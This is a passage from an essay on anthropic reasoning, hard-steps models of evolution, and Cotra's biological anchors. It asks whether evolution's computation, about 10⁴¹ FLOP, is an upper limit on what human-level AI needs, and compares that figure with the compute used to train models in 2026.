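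*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) also describes an objection to treating our existence as uninformative, which Whitmire applies to the origin of life. The usual reasoning gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, since we know that it started. Whitmire replies that we should judge evidence by how likely it was before it happened, and on that basis life on Earth favours the view that life starts easily. Whitmire is right that evidence doesn't become worthless once we know it, but the original worry was about how we came to have it. We could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, so finding life on Earth is different from finding it on a planet picked at random.

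SIA faces the opposite difficulty, since it can overwhelm almost any evidence. It multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biology favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. A believer in SIA who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one.

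However, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. We evolved late in our planet's habitable life and see no aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations, but perhaps fewer that evolved late and see no aliens.

If computer simulations can contain conscious observers, simulated people with our experiences could greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and SIA would then favour the hypothesis that we are simulated. The number of such people would depend mainly on the share of the universe's computing material that civilisations claim. Once intelligence is common enough for civilisations to claim most of that material, making intelligence easier to evolve adds few observers. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once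 per solar system, but not with Hard Intelligence.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, we can still learn from features that our existence didn't require. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by 100. The same reasoning applies to cleverness in animals outside our own ancestry.

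Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities, is especially useful evidence on this question. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

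We would exist whether or not any of these other lineages had become clever, so their abilities are good evidence that evolution doesn't need astronomical luck to get from an early nervous system to fairly flexible learning. This rules out many, but not all, of the ways human-level intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

One limit is that these lineages share ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom note that all of them inherited a nervous system, which they say evolved only once, so its origin could have been extremely unlikely. The lineages may also have inherited some less obvious feature of early brains that was essential for intelligence and very hard to evolve. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

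Another is that evolution may not be able to build on an octopus's brain to reach human-level ability, even if that brain works well for an octopus. If human intelligence requires a different kind of brain, octopuses are weak evidence about how hard that kind is for evolution to find.

No other living species has human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans already fill the role of dominant tool-user and may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. So even if human-level intelligence evolves easily from an animal like a crow, the first civilisation on a planet would usually be the only one there.

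Shulman's argument leaves three possible explanations for clever animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from an early nervous system. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of animals like crows or chimpanzees and that of humans. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, which we observe only because we could not have evolved without it.

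### What the timing suggests

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter compared two timescales. Intelligence took over 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in another billion or two. Evolution and the Sun's ageing are different processes, so Carter saw no reason for them to take similar amounts of time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends this premise with a list of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, of which only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year.

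If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should probably have appeared much earlier than we did. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and those that do usually produce it fairly late in their habitable life. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer and is therefore rare.

This is because, in Carter's model, intelligence requires one or more hard steps, which are necessary transitions that take longer, on average, than the planet remains habitable. Each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete.

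The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks. In a simplified version, a burglar has one hour to open two locks by trial and error, one after the other. On average, one takes 10 hours and the other 1,000. Only about 1 burglar in 20,000 succeeds. Among those who do, the first lock opens on average about 20 minutes into the hour and the second about 40 minutes in. If the harder lock took a million hours instead, only about 1 burglar in 20 million would succeed, but the successful burglars' times would be almost the same.

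The timing therefore reveals little about how hard each step was, but it does give a hint about how many there were. With *n* hard steps, the expected gaps between them are equal, and so is the expected gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. The time taken should be about *n* gaps long and the time left about one, so

*n* ≈ time taken / time left

Earth has been habitable for perhaps 4.4 billion years. If it has 1 billion years left, the estimate is four or five hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, which lowers the estimate to about 2.4. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reaches a similar limit with more detailed climate models. Intelligence could still be rare with fewer hard steps,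 because even one could be almost impossible.

The estimate is rough because the actual gaps vary randomly. If intelligence needs *n* hard steps and a planet completes them all, the chance that it does so within a fraction *f* of its habitable period is about *fⁿ*. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years, we arrived after about 80% of its habitable period. Of the planets that complete seven hard steps, 21% would do so at least that early, so seven is quite possible. For 100 steps, the chance is about 1 in 5 billion. If Earth has 1.86 billion habitable years left instead, the chance for seven steps falls to about 8%.

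The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were five, and human intelligence was the last. The chance that at least one of the other four happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is only about 0.5%, but it rises to about 44% for the past 600 million years, roughly the period since early nervous systems. Timing therefore gives good reason to expect at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, but much less reason to expect at most one since early nervous systems.

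These calculations assume that evolution never loses a completed step. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds catastrophes that can undo a step. Intelligence then evolves only if the remaining steps happen before a catastrophe sets evolution back. Where intelligence does evolve, the gaps between steps can therefore be shorter than in Carter's model, so we could be underestimating the number of hard steps.

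### How rare is intelligence?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the difficulty of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They first assumed that the average time for each transition could be anything from about five minutes to ten billion billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated this assumption using dates from the fossil record, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a planet where every transition happened in time.

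The dates rule out very fast transitions but barely distinguish slow ones from extremely slow ones. Under the starting assumptions, there was an 18% probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. After updating on the dates, that probability fell to 0.03%, and there was still an 11% probability that the chance was better than 1 in 10²⁴, or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

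The fossil dates therefore greatly lower the estimate, but how far depends heavily on the longest transition times the starting assumptions allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but argue that the limit would have to be implausibly short to reverse their conclusion. In a version with three transitions, the probability that intelligence had better than a 10% chance of evolving reaches 10% only if the assumptions rule out average transition times above about 40 billion years. They also acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse the conclusion.

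Finding that an evolutionary transition happened twice would matter far more than finding that it happened earlier than previously thought. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely.

### Did life have to wait for the Earth?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each appears to have arisen only once, and the gaps between them average 840 million years, which seems to support Carter's model.

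But a transition can look unique without being unlikely. Other lineages may have made it and died out without leaving a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago, separately from the cell that gave rise to algae and plants over a billion years ago. Biologists had long treated the earlier acquisition as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if the group had lived and died out a billion years ago, we probably wouldn't know that the event had happened twice. The first lineage to make a transition can also prevent others from succeeding, as the first oxygen-producing bacteria may have done by outcompeting any later ones.

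Mills and colleagues propose that humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. Humans need at least half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this view, human-level intelligence could have evolved fairly quickly once conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

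In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that each transition might have waited for the right conditions, but that this doesn't explain why the gaps between transitions are so similar in length to each other and to the time Earth has left. It also doesn't explain why we see no civilisations spreading through space, because if intelligence is common, something else has to stop them.

The even spacing is less convincing than Hanson suggests. Carter's model predicts equal gaps only on average, and a single planet's gaps should usually be quite uneven. If five hard steps occur at random times, the longest of the four gaps between them will be more than three times the shortest in about nine cases in ten. The observed gaps differ by a factor of two or three, which is more regular than the model would usually produce. The match with the time Earth has left is harder to dismiss, though it could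 be a coincidence. On the missing civilisations, Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky in detail.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested part of the oxygen explanation. In their model, land vertebrates could evolve only once oxygen was high enough, and intelligence could evolve only after land vertebrates. This made fast transitions more plausible, but there was still more than a 60% chance that the odds of intelligence evolving were below 1 in 10¹². But this result depends on the same broad starting assumptions, which someone who accepts the explanation by Mills and colleagues has little reason to share.

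Observations of planets around other stars could help decide between these views. Many older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres if there are no hard steps, but almost none should if the origin of life or of photosynthesis was a hard step.

More recently, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that two transitions were especially hard: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Each requires both a code and something that can interpret it, and the code and its interpreter are of little use without each other. For example, the instructions for building the molecules that read the genetic code are themselves written in that code. They call their proposal a conjecture, and the shared structure alone doesn't show that either transition was improbable enough to count as a hard step.

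### What survives for AI

Under SIA, evolution almost certainly didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, so the main premise of Moravec's and Chalmers's argument is secure. It doesn't follow that engineers will succeed soon. Shulman notes that people managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission more easily than evolution could, because they can use theory and search deliberately. But evolution had enormous populations and a very long time, so how far people's advantages carry over to intelligence is a separate question.

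Under SSA, the argument is weaker but still useful. The existence of clever animals makes it unlikely that the path from early nervous systems to crow-level ability was extremely hard, unless those animals inherited some rare advantage. The timing also makes it unlikely that there was more than one hard step after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. These findings matter most for AI because they concern brains. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of complex cells, they would not be an obstacle for engineers, who already have computers.

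Shulman points out that if the hard steps came early, with none between chimpanzees and humans, chimpanzee-level AI might give little warning before human-level AI arrived. But there may have been one hard step between chimpanzees and humans. If that step was language, as Prokopenko and colleagues propose, AI developers have already avoided much of it by training models on human text. If the hard step was an earlier one that produced an unusually extensible brain, developers might be able to learn the design by studying animals that inherited it.

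The explanation by Mills and colleagues is also encouraging for AI, since AI development doesn't depend on oxygen levels. But it is mainly about why humans evolved when they did. It removes one argument that intelligence is hard to find without showing that it is easy to find.

If Hard Intelligence were true, evolution's success would be weak evidence about whether engineers can succeed, and repeating evolution on a computer might require simulating a vast number of planets. Human-level AI could still be possible.

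## What follows for forecasts based on evolution's computation?

If evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human minds, a computer that repeated evolution's computation should produce something similar. The amount of computation involved would then be a rough upper limit on what human-level AI requires. Researchers measure this total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a computer or a brain. The estimates are so uncertain that people mostly compare exponents. For example, 10⁴² FLOP is one order of magnitude, or ten times, more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

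### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tried to work out when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its starting points, the evolution anchor, is the computation that all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans, which Cotra estimated from three inputs.

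1. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time. Most were tiny, like today's nematodes, a group of small worms.
3. Each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, a guess based on a well-studied worm with about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

Multiplying the second and third figures gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second for the whole planet, and 10¹⁶ seconds at that rate gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Today's roughly 7 billion humans, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, add up to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, almost as much as the worms. But the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, so the anchor is mostly an estimate of the computation done by worms' nervous systems.

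Cotra didn't think this was the most likely amount. She weighted each of her six anchors by her probability that it was the right guide to how much computation training would take with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
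| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It ranges from seconds for predicting the next word to years for skills whose benefits appear slowly.

The evolution anchor therefore served mainly as a soft upper limit. Cotra gave a 90% probability that that much computation or less would be enough for transformative AI, and assumed for the remaining 10% that it wouldn't arrive this century. She thought engineers could probably do better than evolution, but she kept the estimate centred on 10⁴¹, partly to make up for omissions such as the computation needed to simulate DNA in animals with very few neurons.

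Cotra converted FLOP into dates by projecting how quickly algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and budgets would grow. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, summarizes the result in *grokking bioanchors* as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor also starts from evolution, but it uses the information evolution produced rather than the computation it performed. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to list every connection in a brain. Evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for building brains, and Cotra considered whether engineers could do the same by training a model with about one parameter per byte of the genome.

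The computation needed is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, *H* is the length of each learning episode in seconds, and *N* is the number of episodes. Cotra set *F* at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for a human brain, and *H* at about five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. She estimated *N* from how the data needs of existing networks grow with their number of parameters. Her median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP works out at about 2 billion episodes, or two to three per parameter. That is about 30 million times less than the evolution anchor, because it assumes that modern training methods replace blind search.

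She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. An ordinary network with the same computing needs would have about 400,000 times as many parameters, and nobody knew how to shrink one that far. As a check, she noted that a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so if genome size determined the difficulty, about $2 million of computation should have been enough to train a mouse-like model to pick up new video games quickly. No such model existed in 2020. By 2023, DeepMind's adaptive agent could work out unfamiliar tasks in a simulated world about as fast as people, which weakens this objection.

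### An earlier estimate, in rates and totals

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, which gives 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. The computation needed to simulate these neurons depends on how closely the simulation has to follow each one.

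| Level of detail | FLOP per second per neuron | Total FLOP for a billion years | FLOP per second to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated as units | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁴ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | up to 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴⁴ |

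Shulman and Bostrom published only a range, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, for the speed a computer would need to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is a total, so it can't be compared directly with these speeds. A computer running at 10³¹ FLOP per second for a year performs only about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. The lower end of the range also looks like a mistake, because Shulman and Bostrom's own inputs give 10³⁴. A figure of 10³¹ would mean simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second, while the least demanding model they mention needs about 1.

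With the least detailed neuron model in the table, the total is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is very close to Cotra's, but this agreement depends on choosing that model. Cotra's figure for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 per neuron for roughly 10¹¹ neurons. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would have performed 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That is probably too high, since human neurons have unusually many connections, but it shows that the counting method alone can change the total by a factor of 10,000.

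Estimates of evolution's computation can also be checked against the energy available. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Ege Erdil that treats the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at that minimum the Earth's energy would be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, mainly because real systems are far less efficient and most of the energy never reaches a living thing. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

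Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They regard these as upper limits because most of nature turns energy into computation less efficiently than humans do. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's central estimate, but the numbers are too imprecise for this to be a contradiction. The limits make it less likely that nervous systems performed vastly more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. They don't apply to *simulating* evolution, since imitating a natural process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

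### Is 10⁴¹ FLOP really an upper limit?

Critics have proposed corrections in both directions. Few of them come with good evidence for their size.

| Correction | Change in the exponent | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated world shared by all the animals | almost none | Speeds of real computers, but a guessed level of detail |
| A separate computer for each worm's surroundings | +7 | Arithmetic, but nobody has shown that this is necessary |
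| Simulating every atom | +19 | Guesses |
| Luck hidden by observation selection | 0 to +6 | A speculative model of alien civilisations |
| Specifying what to search | up, amount unknown | None |
| Avoiding evolution's wasted effort | −5, −10 or −25 | None |
| Learning from human text | down, amount unknown | None |

The first three concern the environment. Sempere points out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to a world, so repeating evolution means computing the world too. Training a Go program, for example, requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network. Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be. His examples ranged from the game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

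Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation these examples would add. Running Minecraft's recommended hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. But the Minecraft estimate is for a single game, and simulating evolution would require a world for 10²¹ animals.

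One reply to Sempere allows for this by dividing the Earth's surface into 5 trillion squares, each 10 metres wide, and giving every square a computer that performs 10¹² FLOP per second. Together the computers would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, half the figure for the neurons, so adding them would barely change the exponent. If every worm gets its own computer instead, the total rises to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, even at 10¹¹ FLOP per second each. A blogger estimated 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating every atom, assuming one FLOP per atom per second, which is almost certainly too little.

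These larger figures matter only if intelligence can't evolve in a simpler world. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and that testing an animal's competence could take far less computation than simulating its whole life. That seems right, though nobody has evolved a general intelligence in a simple world. Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts by between 0.1% and 10%.

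How much luck evolution needed is harder to estimate. If human-level intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰, repeating the whole history 10²⁰ times would add 20 to the exponent of the compute estimate. Under the hard-steps model, running one simulated world for longer takes far less computation. With six hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises with roughly the sixth power of the time available, as long as that chance is small. A run about 2,000 times as long therefore offsets odds of 1 in 10²⁰ and adds only about 3 to the exponent.

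Erdil used Robin Hanson's model of how rare expanding civilisations are to put the correction at 6 or less. He also argued that it could be zero if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, since the model makes a hard step unlikely in so short a time. Hard steps that came before nervous systems, such as the origin of life, don't count towards the correction. But if Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario is true, adding 6 is far too little.

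Jennifer Lin's more basic objection is that we may not know how to use 10⁴¹ FLOP. Evolution searched among brains that differed in their wiring, feedback loops and ways of changing during life. To repeat that search, a programmer would first have to specify which designs to include, and Lin argues that we don't know how. If the search leaves out the designs that work, no amount of computation will find them. Counting the possible designs doesn't give a useful limit either, since just 1,000 connections, each present or absent, allow about 10³⁰¹ networks.

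### Why engineers might need much less

Natural selection rarely selected for intelligence. A large brain is a net advantage only under particular conditions, and much of selection acted on other traits, such as parasites' defenses against immune systems and immune systems' defenses against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck in places a designer could avoid. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that eliminating these inefficiencies could save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computation. They offer these numbers to show how little is known, not as estimates.

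Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on the food supply, not on how many a search for intelligence needed. If a millionth as many animals would have been enough, the exponent in the compute estimate falls by 6. She also notes that survival is a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can die in a flood. An engineer can instead give every candidate the same puzzles, starting with easy ones, and keep those that solve the most.

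Someone who starts with a system as capable as a chimpanzee might also face a much smaller job than someone who starts with a worm. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10 million. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, 10 million people living throughout the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would have performed about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than the anchor.

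Engineers also don't have to rely on random mutations, because training can calculate which direction to move each weight. In a million-weight network, calculated steps have a thousandfold advantage over random ones. That doesn't justify simply subtracting 3 from the exponent, because natural selection tests many mutations at once and combines the good ones through sex. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he thought evolutionary search was inefficient. This reflects his judgement of the anchor's relevance and doesn't change its size.

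Training on human text may save the most computation. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each brain had run for 32 years at Cotra's rate, all human brains together would have performed about 10³⁵ FLOP. Only a tiny part of that thinking was written down, but a language model gets the results for little more computation than it takes to read them. Nobody has measured how much computation a model would need to become equally capable without human text, so we don't know how much to subtract from an estimate based on evolution.

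The corrections that raise the exponent mostly apply to repeating evolution faithfully, which no AI company is attempting, while the corrections that lower it apply to what the companies do. This makes 10⁴¹ FLOP a reasonable upper limit for engineers who know roughly what to train and what to train it on. Engineers who don't know this might fail even with that much compute.

### How far below the anchor training is now

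According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. 10²⁶ FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the planet's nervous systems would perform that much computation in ten seconds.

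According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes RL as well as pretraining. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. Even 10²⁷ FLOP would leave a gap of 14 orders of magnitude.

The comparison understates the compute behind training in two ways. First, the figure for one model leaves out failed experiments and earlier models, while the evolution anchor includes all of evolution's failed lineages. Second, Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed to train a model with 2020 algorithms, which were much less efficient than current ones. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which is about 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

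### Why the forecast gave such a late date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that Cotra got most of the method right but that her date, around 2050, now looks about twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the review can only compare the forecast with what people expect now. Its explanation of the difference is still useful because we can already check the growth rates Cotra assumed.

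The review uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. In Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, it grew about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI measured growth of 10.7-fold a year. Each year, developers had about 3.6 times as much computation as the year before and used it about 3.0 times as efficiently. The forecasters had expected efficiency to grow by only about 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between forecast and measured growth.

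Small differences in yearly growth add up quickly. Suppose developers start from about 10²³ FLOP, the scale of GPT-3 in 2020, and have to reach 10³⁵, slightly more than Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor. At 3.6-fold a year, covering those 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes about 12. (Cotra's own date was later than this suggests because she expected growth to slow.)

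Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source had studied how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best methods needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has yet achieved. Later research suggested that she should instead have assumed progress faster than the AlexNet rate, because progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

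The anchors made much less difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. Raising the evolution anchor by 6 orders of magnitude would matter even less, since it had only a tenth of the weight and was already out of reach for decades. (Astral Codex Ten gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.) When another analyst put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version and changed nothing else, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

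Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wanted to discard the anchors. He expected new methods to make such calculations irrelevant, just as no amount of effort with the methods of 1900 would have produced the aeroplanes of 1920. Progress since then has mostly come from larger and more efficient versions of the same kind of network, so Cotra was right about the method, though her date was probably too late, as Yudkowsky argued.

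### What the gap is evidence for

Models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP can write software, prove theorems and complete projects that take a skilled person a day. These abilities required far less computation than evolution used, so anyone who treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as the likely requirement for broadly capable AI had an estimate that was far too high. These results don't count against 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit, because an upper limit allows for success with much less computation.

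Evolution and language model training started from different places and produced different things, so the gap doesn't measure how wasteful evolution was. Evolution had to produce nervous systems, bodies that could use them and eventually a species that writes, while a language model starts with the writing. A child also learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, and this efficiency may be what took evolution so long to find. If transformative AI requires it, finding it could take much more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

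The gap is also poor evidence about whether intelligence was easy to evolve. Even if only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produced a species like ours, a model trained on that species' text could still learn with little computation.

The anchor would matter most if current methods stopped improving and developers had to fall back on brute force, but it would still offer little help for decades. Even if the computation available for training kept growing 3.6-fold a year, increasing it by 15 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years, and budgets would run out long before that.
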